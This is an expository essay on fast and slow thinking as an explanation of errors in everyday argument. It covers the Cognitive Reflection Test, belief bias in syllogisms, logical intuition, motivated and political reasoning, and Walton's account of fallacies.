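# Fast and slow thinking as an explanation of errors in everyday argument

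## Two kinds of thinking, and where the model expects arguments to go wrong

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that people think either quickly and without effort or slowly and with effort. Researchers call the quick kind (intuition) Type 1 processing or System 1, and the slow kind (deliberation) Type 2 processing or System 2. The distinction is ancient, but it took its present form in the psychology of reasoning from the 1970s onwards and reached a wide public through *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

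Psychologists first used theories of fast and slow thinking to explain mistakes on logic and probability puzzles. The same theories offer a simple explanation of why people accept bad arguments and reject good ones in everyday life. People form a quick impression of the argument, use it to answer an easier question than the one they should ask, and don't check the result.

### What makes a thought intuitive

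*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defines intuition by its autonomy rather than by speed, which gives the two kinds of thinking only their popular names. Intuition starts whenever its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to, and makes little demand on working memory, the small mental workspace in which people hold and work on a few things. Deliberation does draw on working memory. It allows what the paper calls cognitive decoupling, which means holding a supposition apart from what one believes. People do this when they dislike a conclusion but still ask whether it would follow if the reasons were true.

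*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) contrasts two mental tasks. When your maths teacher walks into the classroom, you recognise her automatically and without effort. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places takes a learned procedure and the will to complete it, and no answer comes to mind while you work.

Intuition is usually fast and unconscious, and it often produces the biased answer on laboratory puzzles. Deliberation is usually slow and conscious, and it more often produces the correct answer. Evans and Stanovich treat these and many other features as correlates, meaning that they usually, but not always, accompany one kind of thinking or the other. So a wrong judgement about an argument doesn't prove that the person relied on intuition. Nor does a fast one, since people can deliberate quickly and casually.

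Intuition can also be right. A chess master sees a good move at a glance because years of practice have made this automatic. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it contains useful cues that people have practised with, and hostile when it lacks such cues or when others arrange the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers do. Much public argument is presumably hostile in this sense, because the speaker wants to persuade and chooses the cues. Critics doubt that thinking divides into two kinds, but the definition is clear enough to derive predictions from.

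### The bat and the ball

A shop sells a bat and a ball for $1.10 together, and it charges $1.00 more for the bat than for the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel lecture, put this down to the way $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, with 10 cents being about the right size for the answer. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Let x be the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, and so:

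x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10
2x = 0.10
x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Any university student can do this sum, but 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong.

Frederick combined the puzzle with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (100 minutes is tempting, but 5 is right). In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is on which day it covered half the lake (24 is tempting, but 47 is right). The test measures the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind", as Frederick put it. Of the 3,428 people who took it, mostly American undergraduates, 33% got no questions right and 17% got all three. Average scores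 ranged from 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to 0.57 at the University of Toledo.

Frederick's evidence that 10 cents comes to mind first is indirect but consistent. Most of the wrong answers are 10 cents. People who got the puzzle right had often written 10 in the margin and crossed it out, and nobody had crossed out 5 in favour of 10. People who answered 10 cents also thought the puzzle was easier. They estimated that 92% of others would solve it, while people who answered 5 cents estimated 62%. And people do far better on a puzzle that has the same form but no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more. Psychologists call the bat-and-ball version a conflict item, because the shortcut and the correct method give different answers.

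### Answering an easier question

People who answer 10 cents seem to have solved a simpler puzzle, in which the bat costs a dollar rather than a dollar more than the ball. Kahneman and Frederick based a general definition of a heuristic on this kind of swap. A person uses a heuristic when they mean to judge one thing but instead judge a related thing that comes to mind more easily. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may instead report how easily they can think of a quick break-up.

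Kahneman's best evidence that people swap a hard question for an easier one comes from an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., described in a short sketch as tidy-minded, a dull writer and fond of corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. The researchers had written the sketch to fit the small fields, so fields that ranked high on resemblance tended to rank low on size (a correlation of −0.65). Psychology graduate students then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They were also told that the sketch was based on dubious tests from Tom's school days, which should have pushed them towards the larger fields. Their ranking still matched the resemblance ranking almost perfectly, at 0.97, which suggests that they judged likelihood by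 similarity despite their training in statistics.

Heuristics survive because they often work. Distant mountains look more blurred than near ones, so blur is a decent guide to distance except on hazy days. But on Kahneman's view, respondents who understand the question can fail to notice that they have answered a different one.

### The corrective model

The corrective model also explains what happens after the quick answer. Researchers call it "default-interventionist", a term Evans coined. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all favour some version of it.

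1. A question or an argument triggers an intuitive answer, often by way of a heuristic. The person does not choose to have it.
2. The answer arrives with a feeling of rightness. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt surer of their first answer spent less time rethinking it and changed it less often. On some tasks that confidence had no relation to being correct.
3. If the feeling is strong and nothing else prompts a check, the person gives the answer as it stands. Most behaviour goes this way, because working memory is scarce.
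4. If difficulty, novelty or motivation prompts a check, the person deliberates, and then keeps the answer, adjusts it or replaces it. Kahneman thinks adjustment is the usual outcome and that people normally adjust too little, because the first impression acts as an anchor.

An error therefore takes two failures, one in producing the answer and one in checking it. This makes the model useful for studying arguments because it gives several places to look for the fault.

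The simplest fault is that people don't check their answer. Kahneman interpreted the bat-and-ball results this way, writing that people "are not accustomed to thinking hard" and will trust a plausible answer.

People may also check their answer and still get it wrong. In 2005 Frederick thought that catching the error in the bat-and-ball puzzle amounted to solving it, but by 2023 he had reason to think otherwise. He and Andrew Meyer ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, and in some of them told people that the answer was not 10. Many still answered 10, and the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2023) called the results "increasingly disquieting". Meyer and Frederick, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), sort people into the reflective, who get it right at once, the careless, who answer 10 and then correct themselves, and the "hopeless", who cannot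 or will not find 5 even after the hint. The forum post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reproduces a version that states the answer and asks people to type it in, and 23% still got it wrong. Some of them were surely not reading, and Marginal Revolution would have liked to see a version with money at stake. Still, carelessness alone cannot explain why people who read the hint stuck to 10. Meyer told CUHK Business School, where he works, that first conclusions can be "very sticky" even when they rest on very little thought.

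Some people deliberate but apply the wrong rule. Kahneman grants that the rules people use in deliberate reasoning "are sometimes false". *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways but did worse, because they gave weight to irrelevant information. In an argument, a student who has learned that appeals to authority are fallacies may dismiss a doctor's opinion about a disease.

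The last possibility is rationalisation, in which a person deliberates only to find reasons for an answer already reached. The evidence comes from a card puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether every card with an A has a 3 on its other side. The right answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but only around 10% of people choose them. Most choose A alone or A and 3, the cards that the rule mentions. They deliberate but still answer wrongly, and they explain their choice by appealing to the logic of the task. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who has ever named such a bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

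### What counts as an error in an argument

An argument is a claim with reasons offered for it, and it can be bad in different ways. A reason may be false even though the conclusion follows, as in "All mammals lay eggs, and dogs are mammals, so dogs lay eggs." The reasons may be true but the conclusion may not follow from them, as in "Everyone in the chess club owns a board, and Priya owns a board, so Priya is in the chess club." Or the reasons may give the claim some support, but not enough, as when someone concludes that zinc cures colds because a neighbour took it and recovered in three days.

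People who believe a false premise often lack a fact, which they can't get by checking their own reasoning. The corrective model is more useful for the chess club and zinc examples, where the text contains everything needed to spot the fault. The two examples differ in how easily anyone can score the answers. Whether a conclusion follows has a yes-or-no answer that can be proved, but whether reasons are strong enough is a matter of degree, so researchers who score people on it must first defend their own standard. They face the same problem with fallacies, types of argument that seem better than they are, because someone has to judge how good the argument really is. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good arguments, and a general habit of suspicion would replace one kind of mistake with the other.

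If people swap questions when they judge arguments, these are likely swaps:

| Question to answer | Easier question people may answer instead | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow? | Do I believe it? | A true conclusion with irrelevant premises |
| Is this expert relevant? | Is this an expert? | A physicist on nutrition |
| How likely is the whole chain? | Can I picture each step? | Five steps, each plausible, all of which must happen |
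| Is the evidence strong? | Does it suit my side? | A careful study that embarrasses one's own party |

The third row depends on arithmetic that people rarely do. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous step has happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%.

All four rows are hypotheses. Kahneman holds that there is no finite list of the things people may substitute. This makes the idea widely applicable, but it is also a weakness, because anyone can invent a suitable substitution for any mistake after the event. The Tom W. experiment guarded against that by putting the hard question and the easy one to different groups and comparing their answers. Claims about arguments should be tested the same way.

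### Wanting a conclusion

Only in the last row of the table is the easier question about what a person wants. Kahneman covers this case with the affect heuristic, in which people's quick liking or disliking of something replaces a judgement about its costs, safety or truth. Psychologists who study how wishes influence judgement mostly call the subject motivated reasoning.

Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods they think most likely to produce it. They still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But they search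 memory selectively without noticing, and so maintain what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity". For example, a student who hopes to do well remembers past successes more readily than failures, and believes that this record justifies the hope.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat accuracy goals and directional goals as independent, so someone may care a great deal about getting the answer right and also badly want it to come out one way. Some authors call all reasoning motivated, since every reasoner has some goal. Hutmacher and colleagues keep to the usual narrower sense, in which directional goals are strong, outweigh the wish for accuracy and bias the conclusion. They suggest that this happens most when the issue touches a person's identity, as when a study against coffee bothers someone who thinks of themselves as a coffee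 drinker. They leave open whether it also happens where identity plays no part.

A judgement that looks biased may not come from a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could reinterpret every study of the subject without mentioning wishes. People might have reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given their prior beliefs, meaning what they held about the question before they met the new argument. Anyone who wants to show motivated reasoning therefore has to separate the effect of a wish from the effect of prior belief, which is difficult because people tend to believe what their side believes.

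### Four predictions

The corrective model makes four predictions about errors in argument that experiments can check.

1. **Haste or mental load increases errors.** If people catch bad arguments by deliberating, then a deadline, or a string of digits to remember while reasoning, should let more bad arguments through. Kahneman reports that deliberation suffers under time pressure and during a second task, and even when "morning people" have to work in the evening. The mistakes must also be of the right kind. As Evans and Stanovich point out, a task that had merely become harder would produce more guessing, whereas the model requires people to drift towards the shortcut's answer.

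2. **Reflective people err less.** High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test should be better at telling good arguments from bad. The test is an impure measure, however. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, stress that its items also require numerical ability, so a link between scores and skill with arguments might reflect a habit of checking, a head for figures or both. Evans and Stanovich add that able people reason better only if they are disposed to make the effort.

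3. **Errors come quickly and without hesitation.** If people do not notice the swap, those who fall for a bad argument should answer fast and feel sure, while those who reject it should take longer and lean towards accepting it first. Frederick's 92% and 62% fit this. Work on the same puzzles has since given some reason for doubt. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* (2018) raises the possibility that people who answer 10 cents sense that something is off, and *Slower is not always better* (2017) uses response times to argue that reluctance to think plays only a limited part in how people do on the test.

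4. **Deliberation reduces motivated reasoning.** If wishes get into a judgement through a quick feeling of like or dislike, people who stop to think should lose some of the bias. Kunda found a good deal of support for this where people simply wanted to be accurate. Those who expected to justify themselves, for example, relied less on first impressions, provided they knew before they saw the information that they would have to do so. Whether it holds when people also want a particular answer is much less certain, because building a case for that answer is itself a form of deliberation. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, argues that goals can steer systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and some researchers go further and hold that deliberation makes partisan bias worse.

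## Syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions

The corrective model is easiest to test on problems where logic determines the right answer. People who should judge whether a conclusion follows may instead judge whether they believe it. Psychologists call this belief bias. They have looked for it since the 1920s and mostly study it with syllogisms.

### Valid but unbelievable, believable but invalid

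A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion that between them relate three categories. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. A valid argument can still have an absurd conclusion, as long as it has an absurd premise to go with it:

> Everything that comes from a plant is healthy.
> Cigarettes come from a plant.
> So cigarettes are healthy.

The first premise is false, but anyone who accepts it must also accept the conclusion. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) use a version of this argument and point out that people judge its logic to be much better when it is about salads, although the change doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows.

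The opposite mistake is to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true:

> All flowers need water.
> Roses need water.
> So roses are flowers.

Roses are flowers, but this doesn't follow from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, show this by replacing roses with humans: all flowers need water, humans need water, so humans are flowers. The premises are still true but the conclusion is false, and this one counterexample is enough to show that the form of argument is invalid. The mistake is to read "all flowers need water" as "only flowers need water".

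### The 1983 experiments

The standard experiment, from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), varies the validity and believability of conclusions independently. Most of the 120 participants, all students at Plymouth Polytechnic, read passages of about 80 words that contained the two premises and were written like news articles, on subjects such as police dogs or smoking. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Another 32 people rated how believable the conclusions were, so the researchers did not have to rely on their own judgement.

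The table gives the smoking arguments from the first experiment, slightly reworded, and the percentage of students in each experiment who accepted arguments of each kind.

| Kind of argument | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 (24 students) | Exp. 2 (64) | Exp. 3 (32) | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 86 | 91 | 89 |
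| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46 | 62 | 53 | 56 |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92 | 66 | 67 | 71 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8 | 13 | 6 | 10 |

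Later authors usually quote the figures in the last column. Evans and colleagues don't print these figures, which are averages of their three experiments weighted by the number of students in each.

The logic is harder than it looks. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. The cheap cigarettes can't be addictive, so some cigarettes are not addictive, even though that sounds odd. But it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and there were also some cheap cigarettes that weren't addictive, both premises would be true and this conclusion would be false.

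Students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity also mattered, so students had not simply judged whether the conclusion was believable. They told valid arguments from invalid ones fairly well when they doubted the conclusion, accepting the valid argument 46 percentage points more often, but poorly when they already believed it, where the gap was only 18 points. Psychologists call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of logic depends on belief.

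On the corrective model, the interaction between logic and belief arises because people accept a believable conclusion and check the logic only if the conclusion strikes them as wrong. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this selective scrutiny. Evans and colleagues considered the idea in 1983 and decided against it, based on recordings of students explaining their answers or thinking aloud. If doubt about the conclusion sends people back to the premises, far fewer students should have talked only about the conclusion when it was unbelievable. The figure fell only from 43% to 38%, much too little to account for the interaction. Students who did go back to the premises were also still swayed more by belief when the argument was invalid and believable than when it was valid and unbelievable.

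Evans and colleagues preferred two other explanations but could not choose between them. One is that people misunderstand "necessarily follows". The invalid conclusions in these experiments were compatible with the premises but not guaranteed by them, so a student who found no contradiction may have felt free to go by belief. The other is that the materials were flawed. Raters put the "true" conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have encouraged acceptance more strongly than rejection.

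In the recordings, 68% of students who accepted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, and 26% brought in irrelevant information. Among those who rejected it, the figures were 19% and 63%. Evans and colleagues thought these comments were partly a true account of how the students had reasoned and partly rationalisation after the fact. On about a quarter of the problems in the think-aloud groups, students worked properly from the premises to the conclusion. They showed less belief bias on these problems, but still accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

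### Answering against the clock

If people overcome belief bias by deliberating, hurrying them should make it worse. In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared people who had ten seconds for each syllogism with people who had no time limit. The limit substantially reduced correct answers and substantially increased belief bias, meaning that hurried people relied more on what they already believed. This is the classic support for the first prediction of the corrective model.

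However, the experiment shows less than it seems to. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, accept that correct answers take time, but point out that this doesn't tell us what people thought of first. Someone who worked through the logic from the start, without ever considering the believable answer, would also need more than a few seconds. Results also differ between studies. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 experiment in which shorter presentation times did not increase belief bias, and a 2017 paper suggesting that extra time can make people more likely to answer according to belief.

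### First answers that are already right

Researchers use the two-response method to find out what people think of first. People see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind. Then they see it again, take as long as they like, and give a final answer. If the corrective model is right, correct first answers to conflict items should be rare.

The weak point of the method is that people may deliberate a little before their "first" answer. Bago and De Neys made deliberation progressively harder in four online experiments with 419 people. One group was only told to be quick. Another had three seconds, roughly the time other people had needed just to read the problem and click on something. A third group had to remember a pattern of four dots in a grid while answering, which takes up working memory. The last group had both the deadline and the memory task.

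Half the problems were syllogisms of the roses-and-flowers kind. The other half were base-rate problems, where a base rate is the share of each group in a population. For example, a study contains 995 accountants and 5 clowns, and one person from it, L, is funny. The task is to judge whether L is more likely to be a clown or an accountant. There are 199 accountants for every clown, so L is more likely to be a clown, as the stereotype suggests, only if funny people are over 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants. Even if 90% of clowns are funny, that would require fewer than about one accountant in 220 to be funny.

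On the conflict items, averaged over the four experiments, the answers went like this:

| First answer, then final answer | Syllogisms | Base-rate problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 48% | 57% |
| Right, then right | 42% | 30% |
| Wrong, then right | 6% | 10% |
| Right, then wrong | 4% | 3% |

The most common outcome was a wrong answer that people did not correct, as expected under the corrective model. But when people ended up right, they had usually been right from the start, in 88% of cases for syllogisms and 75% for base-rate problems. Time to think raised the share of correct answers only slightly, from about 46% to about 48% on conflict syllogisms and from 33% to 40% on conflict base-rate problems.

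Over the whole set, the first answers were right about 62% of the time. Half the syllogisms were conflict items and half were not, so anyone who guessed, or went purely by belief, would average 50%. With only two options, the 46% alone could be lucky guesses, but the overall accuracy indicates that participants picked up something about the form of the argument within seconds.

People also gave correct first answers when their working memory was busy. The share of conflict syllogisms that people got right both times was 35% in the group with instructions only and 50% in the group with both the deadline and the dots. That rise may be partly an artefact, because Bago and De Neys had to drop about 17% of the trials in the last group, where people missed the deadline or forgot the dots. Even so, a fall would have fit the corrective model much better. People who were right both times were very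 confident, as were those who were wrong both times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are quick and confident while correct answers are slow and hesitant.

Bago and De Neys conclude that intuition can prompt the logical answer as well as the believable one, and that people usually give whichever answer is prompted more strongly. Researchers use the term "logical intuition" for the fast, effortless sense of what logic or probability requires. Thompson et al. (2018) cite similar results from another team, whose participants gave answers in line with logic and probability under a very tight deadline.

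### When logic gets in the way of belief

Another way to look for logical intuition is to tell people to ignore logic and see if they can. According to the corrective model, belief comes quickly and logic slowly. Belief may therefore interfere when people judge whether a conclusion is valid, but logic should come too late to affect their judgement of whether it is believable.

Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, gave students arguments such as "if a child is happy, it cries; this child is happy; so it cries". A cue told them to judge whether the conclusion was valid on half the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. When logic and belief disagreed, accuracy fell from 97% to 73% on the validity question and slightly more, from 93% to 63%, on the believability question. The argument's validity made students less accurate even when they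 only had to say whether happy children cry.

For arguments of the form "if p then q; not q; so not p", and for simple syllogisms, belief interfered with judgements of validity about as much as validity interfered with judgements of believability. For complex syllogisms, which were harder, a conflict between the two lowered students' scores by 21 points on the validity question but only 9 on the believability question, and their validity judgements on conflict items were at chance.

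One of these complex syllogisms was "no boats are stamuses; some yachts are stamuses; so some yachts are not boats". Apart from the invented word "stamuses", it has the same form as the valid arguments in the first 1983 experiment. The corrective model may therefore fit the classic results partly because the classic problems were hard. When the logic is easy and the belief is less obvious, the logical response can come before the belief-based one.

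This evidence has some weaknesses. In the first experiment, accuracy showed that logic interfered with belief more than belief interfered with logic, but response times did not. The statistical evidence that this balance shifts with difficulty is strong only when Trippas and colleagues compare the two experiments. Students also took between four and five seconds even on the easier arguments, which is long enough for a little deliberation.

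### Logic, or something that looks like it

In 2025 two papers questioned whether any of this involves logical reasoning. Handley, who worked with Trippas on the earlier paper, is an author of both.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, begin by noting that the conclusions of valid arguments tend to match the wording of the premises. In "if p then q; p; so q", the conclusion repeats part of the first premise, but in the usual invalid comparison, "if p then q; p; so not q", it doesn't. A person who knows no logic but accepts any conclusion that matches the premises will therefore appear to sense validity.

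To separate the effect of matching from that of validity, they added arguments that match but aren't valid, such as "if John is hungry, he has eaten too little; he has eaten too little; so he is hungry". This has the same fault as the argument about roses, since John might have eaten too little because he was ill and had no appetite. They compared it with a version that ends "so he is full", which is also invalid and doesn't match. Then they asked 202 students whether the conclusions were believable. With the ordinary pairs, students accepted the valid argument 48 points more often than the invalid one. When neither argument was valid, they still accepted the matching one 46 points more often, so validity seemed to add almost nothing to the effect of matching.

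Ghasemi and colleagues then taught the students some logic and asked again. In a second experiment, with 130 students, they used only the simplest forms and gave people up to three attempts to score 90% on a test. When these students judged validity, training cut the advantage of matching invalid arguments over non-matching invalid ones from 93 points to 21. When they judged believability, the advantage did not reliably fall. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that if a feeling for the rules had been shaping the believability judgements, knowing the rules better should have changed them.

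The strength of the training result as evidence depends on where logical intuitions come from. If they come from years of practice, one session would hardly change them. Ghasemi and colleagues answer that short training is meant to activate knowledge people already have, and they cite experiments in which it improved quick answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The comparison between matching and non-matching invalid arguments doesn't depend on this dispute, and it seems to be the stronger evidence.

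In their second experiment, however, validity had a small effect beyond that of matching. The gap in believability judgements was 72 points for the ordinary pairs and 55 for the pairs without a valid member. Matching also can't easily explain the first answers that Bago and De Neys collected. Their invalid syllogisms repeat the same terms as the valid ones in a different order, so a person who merely matched terms would accept both and be right half the time, but participants were right 62% of the time. Some other surface feature might explain this, but nobody has yet shown which.

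Kosourikhina and Handley challenge a different kind of evidence, the signs that people detect conflict. People often take longer over conflict items, or feel less sure, even when they answer wrongly. The same observation is the basis for the suggestion that people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle sense that something is wrong. The usual explanation is that people have a logical intuition that conflicts with the answer they give.

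But if the quick feeling is that "roses are flowers" follows, then feeling and belief agree, and there is no conflict. The conflict should instead arise with "humans are flowers", which researchers count as a no-conflict item because it is both invalid and unbelievable. Kosourikhina and Handley found this pattern in 94 students. On valid arguments, confidence was lower for conflict items than for no-conflict items, as usual (69 against 76 on a scale of 100). On invalid arguments, it was higher for conflict items (72 against 66). Response times when students got the conflict items wrong also reversed the usual pattern on invalid arguments.

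They also gave the same students arguments made of nonsense words, allowing seven seconds for each. The students accepted 73% of the valid ones and 66% of the invalid ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Those who accepted more of the invalid nonsense arguments also accepted more of the invalid ones with real content. So the clash people notice is between what they believe and what feels as if it follows. That feeling is often wrong for invalid arguments, so it is unreliable in the cases where people need a warning.

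Not all the recent evidence points this way. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, had people judge the probability that someone belonged to a group, either from the description alone or from the numbers alone. With base rates such as 995 to 5, the average score for how well judgements fit the instructions fell from 83 when the description and numbers agreed to 61 when they disagreed. Scores fell about as much for people who had to ignore the numbers as for people who had to ignore the description. With milder base rates such as 700 to 300, the drop was smaller, from 67 to 57, and a third experiment with totals of about a hundred gave the same pattern.

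Word matching can't be the explanation here, because no conclusion repeats a premise. But "995" stands out next to a group's name, and a person could be drawn to the bigger number without understanding probability. Zhu and colleagues also set no deadline or memory task, and people took six to eight seconds to type in an estimate, so some of them may have deliberated. It seems fairly safe to say that people quickly pick up on something that often points to the right answer on simple problems. It is much less clear whether this should be called logic, and it is a separate question whether it helps with everyday arguments.

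### Political syllogisms

Nearly everyone doubts that cigarettes are healthy. But people disagree about whether abortion is murder or whether tax increases harm the economy, so belief bias should lead the two sides to make opposite mistakes.

Gampa and colleagues tested this on 924 visitors to a psychology website, who placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Each person judged 16 syllogisms, half valid and half not, half with liberal conclusions and half with conservative ones. In one of them, the premises were that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and the conclusion was that marijuana should be illegal. The instructions were to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

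People judged 73% of the arguments correctly, so politics did not override logic. But each step towards the conservative end of the political scale made a person about 4 points less likely to accept a liberal conclusion and about 4 points more likely to accept a conservative one. Liberals and conservatives were each better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions.

Two further studies were closer to ordinary argument. In one, 1,489 people had a short lesson in logic and then judged arguments in conversational language, such as an imaginary judge's reasoning about abortion. In the other, Gampa and colleagues used a nationally representative sample. The bias appeared both times but was weaker. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if people's errors had nothing to do with their side, fell from 2.20 in the earlier study to 1.26 and then 1.17 in these two.

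Gampa and colleagues found that ideology was linked to errors through people's beliefs about the specific conclusions. These results can be explained without motivated reasoning. A conservative who accepts a bad argument that taxes harm the economy may do so because the conclusion sounds true, which is the same reason anyone accepts a bad argument that roses are flowers. Studies of political syllogisms therefore leave open Kunda's old problem of telling a wish from a prior belief.

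*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) reports three studies in which political ideology affected how people reasoned about political syllogisms, and bonuses for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A fourth study found the same pattern for environmentalism. If people fell for congenial arguments only because they didn't bother to check them, the bonuses should have helped. Evidently they did not know where they were going wrong, much like those who stuck to 10 cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle despite the hint.

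According to the thesis of motivated System 2 reasoning, people use deliberation to defend what their group believes, so those who tend to think analytically should be more partisan. *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (2020) found the usual bias, with liberals and conservatives each accepting more of the conclusions that suited them, but it was no stronger in people who scored higher on cognitive reflection.

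Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson found in *Motivated formal reasoning*, a study from outside the United States, that participants judged more syllogisms correctly when the right answer suited their politics, especially on refugees, climate change, gender-neutral education and the marketisation of schools. Ideology made no difference on syllogisms without political content. Aspernäs says in PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022) that the researchers "found flawed reasoning on both sides of the political spectrum".

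Among left-wing participants, the more analytical thinkers did better on every kind of syllogism. Among right-wing participants, they did better on the non-political ones and on those where the correct answer favoured the left, but not on those where it favoured the right. So on both sides, analytical thinkers were better at judging arguments whose correct answer was unwelcome, where bias would have led people astray. This is the opposite of what we would expect if System 2 reasoning were motivated. However, neither study made anyone think harder. Both compared people who differ in how they tend to think, and if Bago and De Neys are right, much of the better reasoners' advantage may come from better first answers.

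## Textbook fallacies and arguments for one's own side

Few everyday arguments are syllogisms. Most give reasons that make a claim more likely without guaranteeing it. Textbooks sort the bad ones into types of fallacy, such as appealing to the wrong kind of authority or concluding that one event caused another because it happened first. Under the corrective model, the obvious explanation is that people fall for these fallacies because the arguments feel right and people don't check them. Philosophers worked out this explanation in some detail before psychologists tested it.

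### How a good argument turns into a fallacy

Many fallacies are careless versions of reasonable arguments, as Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, points out. Take the appeal to authority. Nobody can check everything for themselves, so it often makes sense to argue like this:

> This person is an expert.
> This person says that A is true.
> If an expert says that something is true, it is plausibly true.
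> So A is plausibly true.

Experts make mistakes, so the argument stands only until someone finds a good reason against it. Walton lists six questions that a careful listener would ask:

1. How credible is this person as an expert?
2. Does the claim belong to their field?
3. What did they actually say, and does it imply the claim?
4. Are they trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Do they have evidence?

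Anyone who appeals to an expert should be ready to answer questions about the expert's credibility and field, what the expert said, and what evidence the expert has, and the argument fails if they can't. But a listener who suggests that the expert is dishonest, or that other experts disagree, needs some evidence for that.

The heuristic leaves out nearly all of this and goes straight from "an expert says A" to "A". Walton calls a stripped-down pattern of this kind a parascheme. It often works. In a case Walton takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, doctors use a shortcut with at most three facts (blood pressure, age and heart rhythm) to sort heart attack patients into high and low risk, and do so more accurately than some complex statistical methods. So a fallacy looks better than it is because it has the same core as arguments that people rightly accept every day. Someone can fall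 for it without knowing the full pattern, because they are applying a shortcut that usually works to a case that needed more thought.

Suppose a film star says that a skin cream cures acne. She may believe that it cured hers, but she has no medical training. If the advertiser presents her as a medical expert, the argument has a false premise, and Walton hesitates to call that a fallacy. The word fits better if she is an expert in something else and the listener has skipped the question about her field. Walton thinks that answering every doubt about a medical claim with "you're not a doctor" is even worse, because it treats experts as infallible and rules out all six questions at once.

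Walton extends the idea to arguments from missing evidence. "Nobody has shown that it's false, so it's true" is a bad argument unless someone would have shown it was false by now if it were. Historians have found records of medals for living Roman soldiers but none for dead ones, and if they have searched thoroughly, it is fair to conclude that Rome didn't give medals to dead soldiers. The idea also covers appeals to fear. A sign outside a 2009 town hall meeting on American health care reform read "Obama lies, grandma dies", which encourages people to reject the reform without asking whether it would cause such deaths.

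Walton cites little psychological evidence. In *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, Oswald and Lewiński like his idea but doubt that people have a separate shortcut for each type of argument, and think that a few general ones might be enough. They discuss Sally Jackson's earlier proposal that people accept what others tell them unless it clashes with their beliefs or they distrust the speaker. Even then, Jackson held, people stop examining an argument once further thought would take more effort than the issue is worth to them.

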